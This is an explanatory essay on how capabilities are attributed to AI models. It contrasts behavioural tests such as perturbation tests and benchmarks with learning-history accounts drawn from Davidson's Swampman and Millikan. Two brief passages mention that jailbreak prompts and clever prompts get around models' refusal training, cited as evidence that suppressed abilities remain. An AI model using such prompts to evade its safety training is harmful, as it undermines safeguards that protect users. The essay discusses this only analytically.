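# Attributing capabilities to AI models: behavioural tests versus learning history

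## What is claimed when a model is said to have an ability

Attributing a capability to an artificial-intelligence (AI) model means claiming that it can do a certain kind of thing, such as adding numbers, translating French or finding a bug in a program. "Capability" and "ability" are interchangeable in this use. A claim that a model can add covers sums it has never been given as well as those it has already done. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and regulators rely on them when they assess its risks. The claims are usually based on test scores, but whether a score is enough to justify them is disputed. Some philosophers and machine-learning researchers attribute abilities to a model based on how it behaves across many varied tests. Others look at how the model came to behave that way, that is, what it learned from and what its training selected for.

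A model that answers 90% of the questions on an arithmetic test correctly may be able to do arithmetic, but there are other possible explanations for the score. If the test was short, the model may have been lucky. A model that gets 80% of sums right over the long run will score 18 or more out of 20 about one time in five. The model may also have used a shortcut, a rule that works only because of a regularity peculiar to the test or the training data. For example, if the test is multiple-choice and only the right option ends in the right digit in nine questions out of ten, a model can reach 90% by adding the final digits and ignoring the rest. Or the questions and answers may have been on a website included in the training data, a leak known as contamination, and the model may be reproducing answers it has stored.

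A lucky success is a correct result that the same process would not reliably produce again, so a longer test exposes it. The model that gets four in five questions right has practically no chance of reaching 90% on a test of 1,000 questions instead of 20. A longer test does not expose the final-digit rule if the added questions are of the same kind, or stored answers if they come from the same website. Those successes are spurious, meaning that they are correct and often repeatable but come from something other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

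### Models, training and tests

The models discussed here are artificial neural networks, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as systems that learn to perform tasks from data instead of following explicitly programmed rules. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes on the output. The weights and the wiring together determine what the network computes. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, over millions or billions of examples. The starting weights are usually random, and a number called the seed fixes them, along with other random choices such as the order of the examples.

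A language model learns to predict text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. It writes an answer one token at a time, computing new probabilities from the lengthened text after each addition. Many systems draw each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same model can get the same sum right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

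Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text and code. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of good responses to prompts and on responses that people have ranked. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating a correct answer. A scoring rule or a second model grades the attempts, and the updates make the kinds that scored well more likely. The data, the objective, the starting weights and the sequence of updates make up a model's training history. A model also has a separate selection history, because developers often train several versions, or save copies at intervals, and keep the one that does best.

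A benchmark is a standard test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of benchmarks, lists their parts as a learning problem, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric that turns answers into a score, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, an early example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small image, and the metric is the share of images the model labels correctly. The evaluation set is held out, meaning that the model does not see it during training. When a language model is pretrained on much of the internet, the benchmark's design no longer keeps the two sets separate, so someone has to check whether the training data included the evaluation set.

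### One success, one failure and a general ability

Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was, in a thin sense, able to roll a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), an entry revised in 2025, contrasts this simple ability with intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. The entry also separates specific from general ability. A trained tennis player at the service line, with ball and racquet, has the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court she lacks it, but she keeps the general ability. What people want to know about a model is mostly of the general sort. (The entry reserves "ability" for agents. Machine-learning researchers do not, and their usage leaves open whether a model is one.)

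A language model can get one answer right by luck among many wrong ones. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Phuong and colleagues ran tasks repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from outputs to which the models gave a low probability. The models could produce a solution, but were unlikely to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability in terms of the probability $P_\theta(q)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ solves problem $q$. The problem is within the model's capability if that probability is at least a threshold $\delta$, effectively impossible if it is no more than a tiny bound $\epsilon$, and unstable if it is in between. The threshold filters out lucky guesses but not memorised answers, since a model that has stored the answer to $q$ will give it nearly every time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop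 for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions. This helps rule out memorised answers, provided the model has not memorised the whole group.

Linguists distinguish performance, which is a system's behaviour on a given occasion, from competence, which is its underlying capacity. The distinction originates with Noam Chomsky, whose followers attribute a speaker's slips to limited memory or attention rather than to a gap in the speaker's grammar. Performance is therefore what Millière and Buckner call defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can show that a system has an ability despite failing, or lacks it despite succeeding.

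A model can fail a test question even when it has the ability being tested. If it works out that 48 + 39 is 87 but writes "The total is eighty-seven", a scoring program that accepts only "87" will mark it wrong. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, seem to have met this problem on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier benchmark study. The average rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was only 0.25 on four tests where models write freely and a program looks for an exact match, compared with 0.74 on the other ten tests in common. The likely cause is that HELM showed the models sample answers before each question and Desai and colleagues did not. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these figures are rough.

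An excuse of this kind needs its own evidence, or it could be used to explain away every failure. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) complain that researchers rarely provide such evidence even for human beings. When the excuse is formatting, the evidence is easy to get. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required format separately and allowing retries.

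### What an ability is, and what counts as evidence for it

Arguments over whether a model can "really" add tend to conflate two questions. One is which facts make it true that the model can add, and the other is what would justify believing that it can. The answers may differ. For example, a banknote is genuine because of where it came from, but a shopkeeper judges whether it is genuine by checking the paper and the watermark.

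With models it could be the other way round: the ability might be wholly a matter of present behaviour, and history might still be indispensable as evidence. The ordinary statistics of test scores already have this shape. Freiesleben and Zezulka write a model's average error on an evaluation set $D_e$ as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ a question, $y_i$ its correct answer and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong one. What researchers want to know is the expected error,

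$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

which is the average penalty over the whole population of questions that the test samples. Nothing in this second formula refers to where $f$ came from. Two models that answer every question alike have the same expected error, whatever happened in training. The step from $\hat{R}(f)$ to $R(f)$ is another matter. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for it: the evaluation data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Independence from the model is a condition on its history. It fails if the developers trained the model on the test questions, and it can also fail if they chose the model for its score on them.

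So even someone who thinks that being able to add just means having a low expected error has to ask what was in the training data. If it included the test answers, the 90% score is much weaker evidence that the model can add. The leak doesn't reduce the model's ability, though. The model may still add perfectly well, and if so, a new set of sums would show it.

Evidence from a model's learning history can also mislead. Computer-vision researchers spent years adapting their models to results on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, which broke the independence condition. In 2019, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, Recht and colleagues gathered new images by the original method and tested well-known models again. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking held, and newer models lost less than older ones. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, newer models should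 not have lost less. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets of images were assembled.

The two accounts differ on what an ability is. On the behavioural account, a model's abilities depend on what it does, or would do, across a range of conditions. One version, which philosophers first developed for people, ties ability to what an agent would do if it tried. On this account, training history can be evidence that a model has an ability, but it is not part of what the ability is.

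On the historical account, whether a model has an ability depends on whether it learned the ability or was selected for it. The account follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's work on biological function, which uses history, and not only present dispositions, to determine what an organ or a learned behaviour is for. A defender of the account can still use test results as evidence of how the model acquired an ability, much as a shopkeeper uses a watermark as evidence that a banknote was officially printed.

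### What a benchmark score can support

Psychologists faced the problem of evidence long before language models existed. They call what a test is meant to measure a construct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains a construct as a theoretical attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as a capability of an AI model. Construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about the construct, or, more simply, how well the test measures what its name says it does.

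Theorists of validity divide along much the same line as the two questions above. Correspondence accounts treat validity as a property of the test, which might hold, for instance, because the construct causes the scores. Argument-based accounts treat it as a property of the interpretation that somebody puts on a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two as compatible, with correspondence supplying the ontology and argument the epistemology, and they build on the argument-based kind. Their scheme is

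$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The scores of a set of models justify an inference only when combined with assumptions, and more ambitious inferences require more assumptions.

Predicting from the 90% score that the model would get about 90% on further questions from the same source requires the three statistical conditions. Predicting that it would do as well on other arithmetic tests requires evidence that performance holds up when the questions change, and often it does not. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, a mathematics competition sat without calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it would not predict success with larger numbers. A claim about arithmetic in general requires an argument that the questions cover the subject and that the metric rewards the right thing. In the ImageNet case, Freiesleben and Zezulka find that scores drop sharply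 on related sets of images while the ranking of models mostly stays the same, so "This model classifies images better than that one" is a much safer claim than any percentage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) similarly argues that when an AI agent, which carries out tasks in several steps, scores 82% on a test, this does not mean that it has 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has assessed the conversion from score to capability.

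Few makers of benchmarks lay out such an argument in full. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned something contested. These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the gaps are too wide to be explained by this disagreement. The review finds GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. Reading the score as a measure of logical reasoning is more problematic, because the problems also require reading comprehension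 and calculation.

Desai and colleagues tested whether the names of benchmarks fit the scores. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Desai and colleagues also predicted each model's answers to single questions. Crediting a model with separate abilities for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, instead of one shared ability, improved the predictions by 0.011 on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. Doing the same for two reasoning tests improved them by 0.016. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

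Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ match their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. These findings make a high score on a "reasoning" test weak evidence of reasoning in particular, but they don't prove that the capability tests are badly made. A single general ability behind all the scores would produce the same overlap between reasoning and knowledge, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, tries to separate capabilities from scores statistically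 by inferring a few underlying capabilities from many benchmarks at once. It reports that these capabilities predict results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than estimates from scaling laws, which relate performance to a model's size and training.

Tests that psychologists have validated on people do not solve the problem. In 2023 Kosinski gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, stories from child psychology about characters with false beliefs, and it did about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes to the stories without changing the inference they required, and performance fell. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but Millière and Buckner's point does not depend on it: a test of this kind supports conclusions about children given assumptions about how human minds arrive at the answers, and those assumptions need separate support before anyone applies them to a network.

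For capabilities like these, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory that specifies what the construct is and how it relates to other constructs, and test data that represent what to look for according to the theory. They concede that this requirement is hard to meet, and there is no agreed theory of reasoning or theory of mind. Addition is more tractable because the correct sum of any two whole numbers is undisputed.

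## The vase expert and the sum: ability defined by behaviour

A model can answer "57" to 23 + 34 without adding anything. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural account of the difference between giving the right answer and being able to add. They adapt an old idea about people, that someone can do something if they would succeed when they tried, and work out what trying could mean for a system that may have no intentions. They identify a model with its architecture and weights, so its training history is not part of the definition.

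### Kevin and the vases

Harding and Sharadin's main example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester could collect vases whose origin is on record, hand them to Kevin one at a time and compare his verdicts with the records. They call each vase a query. In a test of two-digit addition, a query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output matches their sum.

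The tester also has to fix the background conditions, such as the lighting, how long Kevin may look at each vase and whether he may pick it up. For a language model, these include how tokens are sampled and, most importantly, the prompt. A query such as the pair (23, 34) has to be written as a prompt before the model can process it. The prompt might be just "What is 23 + 34?" or it might put the sum at the end of a page of worked sums, and the choice often affects the results.

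If Kevin sees one vase and correctly calls it a forgery, this is very weak evidence that he can spot forgeries, since a coin toss would have been right half the time. Harding and Sharadin therefore require an account of ability to give weight to reliability, so that, other things being equal, more reliable success is stronger evidence of the ability. Their example is an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random from its whole vocabulary, with every token equally likely. UNIFORM could produce any text that a real language model produces, including a correct proof, but hardly any ability claim is true of it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one of them "57", it would begin its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the right number about once in 50,000 attempts, and it would match a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts.

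UNIFORM is a useful check on a measure that machine-learning researchers often use. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates a model's accuracy, its chance of answering correctly in one attempt, from its capability, which depends on whether a correct answer is among the responses it can generate. The paper measures capability by the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, that chance is

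$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

which approaches 1 as $k$ grows for any $p$ above zero, including UNIFORM's. The paper deals with this by counting a question as within a model's range only if $p$ exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. That excludes UNIFORM but not every kind of guessing. The sum of two positive two-digit numbers lies between 20 and 198, so a model that picks a number in that range at random is right once in 179 attempts, which is above the lower threshold. In 128 attempts it has about a 51% chance of hitting the sum at least once. For questions with short answers, then, success in one of many attempts means little without a comparison with guessing. Failure in all of them isn't conclusive either. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* points out that a model with no successes in 128 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, the upper end of the 95%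 confidence interval.

Kevin may also fail when he has the ability, because he is distracted or the light is poor. Harding and Sharadin therefore require an account of ability to distinguish competence from performance, and to explain how an ability can stay the same while results vary with the method of testing. This requirement is pressing for language models, whose scores on many tasks rise when the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for written working. "Jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests, draw out behaviour that ordinary prompts do not. In such cases, it is natural to say that the tester has found a better way to elicit an ability the model already had.

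A model's tendencies can also hinder its use of its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. The paper develops tests for four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and offering opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in performance.

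Suppose Kevin is attentive, the light is good and he sorts a large collection correctly. Harding and Sharadin describe three ways he could still lack the ability. He may remember these vases and their labels from before. He may be sorting the vases by condition, in a collection where the damaged ones happen to be the forgeries. Or he may be guessing, although the chance of guessing right on 20 vases in a row is only about one in a million. The first two have counterparts in AI models, called contamination and shortcuts, and both occur in practice. GPT-4 had memorised most of a set of cause-and-effect questions, and BERT, an early language model, owed much of its success on inference tests to simple rules about word overlap and sentence structure. An account of ability should explain why successes like these are not evidence of the ability and provide a way to identify them. Harding and Sharadin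 call this requirement non-coincidence.

### Why reliable success is not enough

According to Harding and Sharadin, machine-learning researchers mostly work with what philosophers call the orthodox analysis of ability. On this analysis, a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X. The analysis requires reliability, but it also allows that someone who fails in bad lighting may still have the ability, because they might succeed in other conditions. However, it also implies that Kevin is able to detect forgeries, even though he has only memorised the collection.

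The orthodox analysis has a further problem with language models, because the prompt is one of the background conditions and a tester may turn queries into prompts in any way. The tester could write a program that adds the two numbers and puts the result in the prompt, as in "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that can only copy would then succeed on every pair of numbers, so the analysis would imply that it can add.

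Harding and Sharadin respond by adding a condition. On their analysis, a model is able to do X if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries where the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for being directed at X. The copying model's output is directed at repeating a number from the prompt, so its correct answers are not successful attempts at addition.

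This is an explanation by goal, like saying that somebody is running to catch a bus. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations reduce to causes, such as a person's beliefs and desires or the history of the behaviour. Harding and Sharadin think a tester can leave this dispute aside. A good explanation of any kind correctly predicts what would have happened if things had been different, and a tester can check those predictions on a model by changing the conditions.

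### Working the test through a sum

Their test uses perturbations, or deliberate changes to the input. An output is directed at X if and only if the model's output changes when the tester makes changes relevant to X and stays the same when the changes are irrelevant to X. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 is relevant, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" is not. The table shows what to expect from three prompts that have each produced "57".

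| Prompt | If 23 becomes 24 | If "+" becomes "plus" | Best explanation of "57" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | Changes to 58 | Stays 57 | Adding the numbers |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | Stays 57 | Stays 57 | Repeating the requested number |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | Probably changes | Probably changes | Picking a number at random |

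The model that follows the instruction to output 57 will still output 57 when the sum is changed to have a different answer. The model that picks at random may change its answer when the sum is only reworded. It picks from the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, so it would output 57 again after one rewording about 9% of the time, but after all of three separate rewordings only once in 1,331. The rival explanations can also be tested. If the model is repeating the requested number, changing "57" in the instruction to "62" should change its output to 62, and changing "output" to "say" should make no difference.

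An incorrect output can still count as an attempt. A model that doesn't carry will answer 115 to 58 + 67 and 116 to 58 + 68, however the questions are worded. Counting these answers as failed attempts at addition lets the analysis distinguish a model that adds badly from one that isn't adding at all.

A model can satisfy the two conditions without adding. If it multiplies when asked to add, it gives 782 for 23 and 34 and 816 for 24 and 34, however the question is worded, so it passes the test for trying to add. A model that uses the final-digit rule on multiple-choice sums also passes, since it will switch from the option ending in 7 to the one ending in 8. Harding and Sharadin answer that the tester must find changes for which the rival explanations predict different answers. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 leaves the sum at 57 but raises the product from 782 to 792. (Strictly, a relevant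 change must therefore be one that alters the right answer, or a perfect adder would fail here.) Including both 47 and 57 among the options exposes the final-digit rule. How well the test works therefore depends on which alternative explanations the tester has thought of.

To test whether a model is answering from memory, evaluators should ask it something it has never seen. This requires knowing what was in the training data, which commercial developers often keep private. Harding and Sharadin suggest giving the model part of a test item to see whether it completes the rest from memory, but they acknowledge that such checks can fail and ask developers for more transparency.

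### Counting only the attempts

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure. The tester generates many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions. The tester then uses a test chosen in advance to judge whether the model was trying to do X in each output, and discards the outputs where it was not. The model has the ability to do X if and only if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under some set of conditions.

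The number of discarded outputs matters when interpreting the success rate. If the definition required only that a model succeed when it tries, even UNIFORM would satisfy it, because it never attempts a sum. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability it tries to use only on a narrow range of queries. Sensitivity to wording is another reason for caution. Suppose a model gives stable answers to 120 of 200 sums and gets 118 of those right, but its answers to the other 80 change when the tester rewords the question. The procedure discards the 80, so the success rate is 98%. Readers would also want to know that the model made a stable attempt at only 60% of the sums.

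*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Models that were much more accurate than their predecessors still gave inconsistent results from one run to the next and were sensitive to how prompts were phrased. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would treat much of this unreliability as discarded outputs and little of it as failure, so a tester should report the number of discarded outputs as well as the number of failures.

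The distinction between trying and succeeding also helps separate the effects of different prompting methods. On Harding and Sharadin's reading, solved examples in the prompt mostly get a model to attempt the right task, while having it write out its working makes an attempt more likely to succeed. The benchmark study HELM deliberately gave all models the same prompts, but a prompt that suits one model may hamper another, much as dim light might hamper Kevin more than a rival expert. When comparing models, Harding and Sharadin would instead give each one the conditions under which it does best. To rule out prompts that give the answer away, they would rely on the requirement that the model be trying to do the task.

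On this account, it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. Finding one set of conditions under which the model succeeds is enough to show that it has the ability, so denying the ability means ruling out success even on prompts nobody has thought of. Because that search would be endless, Harding and Sharadin suggest training the model slightly further as a practical substitute. If very little training is enough to make it succeed, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability.

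### Objections to "would succeed if it tried"

Philosophers have been finding counterexamples to analyses of this form since the 1950s, and *Are Abilities Dispositions?* by Vetter reviews the best known. J. L. Austin pointed out that an able golfer may try to sink a putt and miss because a gust of wind blows the ball off course. This is a weak objection to Harding and Sharadin's account, which requires only reliable success under some set of conditions, so the tester can choose a calm day.

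Keith Lehrer's objection is more serious. A patient in a coma might move an arm if she tried, but she can't try, and it seems wrong to credit her with the ability. Fine-tuning could put a model in a similar position. Developers train models on human rankings of responses partly to stop them from producing hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly reduces how often a model tries and leaves the ability intact. Their reasons are that the changes to the weights are modest, further training easily undoes them and clever prompts get around them. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt would ever make the model try, although it would still succeed if it did. It would be natural to conclude that the model had lost the ability.

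Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues. Under it, an agent can do X if some action is practically available to it that, if tried, would typically result in its doing X. For a language model, an action's availability would depend on how likely the model is to write text that carries it out. The perfectly trained model has practically no chance of writing hate speech, so under the amendment it would lack the ability to write it. Whether the amendment works for people is still in dispute.

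Vetter objects that people often exercise abilities without trying to. A cyclist who nearly loses her balance on a wet road moves skilfully to recover it, with no time to intend or choose her movements. Harding and Sharadin can accept this more easily than most, because trying in their sense requires no intention. Her movements pass the perturbation test simply because they would have been different if the bicycle had tilted the other way, but not if the road had been a different colour. Because their account requires so little for trying, it comes close to another view that Vetter examines, on which an ability is a disposition to succeed at a performance when one is engaged in it. Vetter argues that this view also has serious counterexamples, at least as an account of what human agents can do.

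### What outputs leave open

Harding and Sharadin present the perturbation test as one way to apply their analysis, but they concede that it cannot separate two abilities that lead to the same outputs under all conditions. For example, if grasping the meaning of words and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together always produced identical text, changing the input could not distinguish them.

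The test also requires both relevant and irrelevant changes, and some tasks seem to allow no irrelevant ones. Harding and Sharadin mention translation, where any change to a sentence may call for a different translation. But translation may still allow irrelevant changes, since a tester can reword the instruction to translate. For other tasks, nobody can state exactly how far a question must depart from its original wording before a memorised answer stops being useful.

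The last limit applies to all behavioural evidence. Any set of outputs has more than one possible explanation. Psychologists narrow these down by making assumptions about people, but testers cannot rely on those assumptions for models.

For these reasons Harding and Sharadin allow testers to inspect a model's internals. Their analysis relies on the best explanation of an output, and only the perturbation test restricts the evidence to inputs and outputs. Many philosophers of action think that explanations that cite a goal ultimately depend on an internal state of the agent. If they are right, whether a model is trying to add depends on what it computes on the way to the answer, which researchers can investigate by altering its internal representations and observing the effects.

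Internal evidence can also serve as a rival definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) compares two ways of making capability precise. One concerns behaviour over a stated range of inputs: a model $f$ has capability $g$ over a domain $A$ if

$$f|_A \approx g$$

meaning that the model's outputs approximately match those of $g$ for inputs in $A$. The other concerns what the model contains. It has a capability for addition if any circuit within it, that is, any part of the network, can perform addition, whether or not that circuit is ever active. A model with a dormant adding circuit would have the capability on the internal definition and lack it on the behavioural one. Harding and Sharadin's verdict would depend on whether some prompt could wake the circuit up.

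Millière and Buckner describe evidence from Kim and colleagues that language models can form a general circuit for solving syllogisms, but that facts stored elsewhere in the network can override it when they conflict with logic. A tester who looked only at the wrong answers might miss the circuit. Still, inspecting a model's internals requires behavioural evidence at some point, because researchers can only call a circuit an adding circuit after checking that it produces sums. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* goes further and argues that methods for matching internal states to psychological categories are too fragile without severe behavioural tests across many contexts.

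Some scientists recommend the opposite approach. Because people readily see minds everywhere, they would treat behaviour as no evidence of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) states roughly that if the feature is absent, observing the behaviour should not change the probability one assigns to the capability. The rule has some appeal for deception, which involves more than misleading output, but it is too strict for addition. Correct answers to a thousand new sums are good evidence that a model can add, even if nobody knows how it does so.

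### A table with every answer

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant as a counterexample to behavioural definitions of intelligence. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the judge's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it responds sensibly to anything the judge types.

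Block grants that the machine can produce sensible replies, but argues that this capacity is not enough for intelligence, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. His example is therefore an objection to a behavioural account of reasoning or understanding, if those words are meant to describe how a system arrives at its output, but not to a behavioural account of abilities that consist in getting the right output.

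A table of sums is a simpler case. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a small program could store the answer to each and recognise the usual ways of asking. If we change 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, it outputs 58. If we instead write "23 plus 34", it still outputs 57. The program passes the perturbation test without doing any addition.

Harding and Sharadin seem willing to accept the result. They think it would be fair to credit Kevin with the ability to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase, or used a rule of thumb that worked on every vase. Relying on memory counts against him only if there are vases he hasn't memorised. Even then he may have a narrower ability, and an auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has seen could reasonably employ him. By the same reasoning, the table can add two-digit numbers but cannot add in general, since it has no entry for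 123 + 34. People similarly say that children who know their tables by heart can multiply up to twelve times twelve.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with the appeal to a model's internals. Internally, the table retrieves entries and performs no calculation. If the internal process determines what an output is directed at, the table is not trying to add, and it lacks the ability that the remark about Kevin implies it has. The most natural solution is to define "adding" as giving the sum by any method that covers the whole range. Retrieval is then a way of adding, and internals help define an ability only when its description includes a method, as in "working it out step by step". Harding and Sharadin do not state this definition, but it fits their remark about the vases.

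In practice, storage limits are a major reason to rule out complete tables. A table for pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, far more than the number of weights in any model, so a model that is reliably right on randomly chosen pairs of that size is not looking up the answers. An hour's typed conversation of 1,000 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, allows 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings, and even the sensible ones would be too many to store. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about language models, which memorise some of their training text but have limited capacity to do so, and which produce sentences that appear nowhere in it. The serious alternatives to an ability are therefore mixtures of memory and shortcuts, which well-chosen perturbations can expose.

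*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. If so, a behavioural account could exclude Block's machine. This argument would not help with the table of sums, which gives exactly the same outputs within its range as a competent adder.

Another reason Block gives for denying that his machine is intelligent is that its programmers thought of its answers, including any clever pun it makes. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block accepts that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence. But to tell the two kinds of machine apart, he argues, we need a notion of intelligent behaviour that is "partly etiological", meaning that it takes account of how the behaviour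 was caused. A programmer could type in a table of sums, and a machine could work out and store an identical one. If that difference in origin matters, we can't detect it from the tables' outputs or present contents.

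## A duplicate made by chance: ability defined by history

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined a person and a duplicate who, like the two tables of sums, differ in how they came about. Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

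Davidson nevertheless thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. Davidson also didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes, or have any thoughts.

The claim about friends depends largely on the meaning of "recognise". Nobody can recognise a person they have never met, just as nobody can be divorced without having married. Swampman would still greet the right people by name. The claim about thoughts is bolder, since the word "thought" does not obviously refer to the past. The word "add" does not obviously refer to the past either. If Davidson would answer "57" to 23 + 34, so would Swampman, and his identical brain would reach the answer by the same steps.

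Ruth Millikan had told a similar story in 1984, in which molecules in random motion happen to form an exact double of the reader. She concluded that the double would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes. As she explains in *On Swampkinds*, Davidson focused on Swampman's lack of any past dealings with the world, while she focused on the double's lack of evolutionary ancestors. Neither story is specifically about abilities, but Millikan later applied the same approach to abilities in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), a book on concepts.

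### Why Millikan denies that abilities are dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Behavioural accounts of ability descend from an analysis G. E. Moore gave in 1911, as Vetter recounts. On Moore's analysis, people are able to do whatever they would do if they chose to. Millikan tries several definitions of this kind in her fourth chapter, *The Nature of Abilities*, and rejects them all.

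An ability to do A can't be just a disposition to do A in some circumstances, because then almost everything would have almost every ability. Hooked up to the right gadgets, any object can help bring about any result. Counting only the circumstances a person is likely to be in doesn't solve the problem, because people are disposed to flatten the carpets they walk on, attract mosquitoes and slip on ice, and none of these is an ability. Adding "if they try" rules out the carpets and the mosquitoes, but it makes the definition too strict, because good swimmers sometimes drown and good cooks sometimes burn the dinner even when they try.

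The most promising version says that people have an ability if they would usually succeed when they tried, in the circumstances in which they would be likely to try. Millikan gives two counterexamples. In the first, a chef knows how to make dodo stew but doesn't know that dodos are extinct. If he tried to make it, he would probably buy other meat that dishonest pedlars are selling as dodo, and so fail, even though he still knows how to make the stew.

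In the second story, a cat called Macaffee has learned to get people to let him in by stretching up and scratching beside the window next to the door. New owners take over the house. They dislike cats and don't intend to let him in, but they install an automatic door for a wheelchair user, with a push button exactly where Macaffee scratches. On the first day, he would open the door if he tried. But Millikan thinks he doesn't know how to let himself in, just as a lottery winner doesn't know how to win the lottery.

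The chef poses no problem for Harding and Sharadin, since he would reliably succeed in a market that sells real dodos. Macaffee is harder for them, because he is trying to get in and would succeed every time. They could say that he has a narrow ability to open this door but no ability to work push buttons, since he would keep scratching in the same place if someone moved the button. That seems reasonable, but it credits him with an ability he has by luck.

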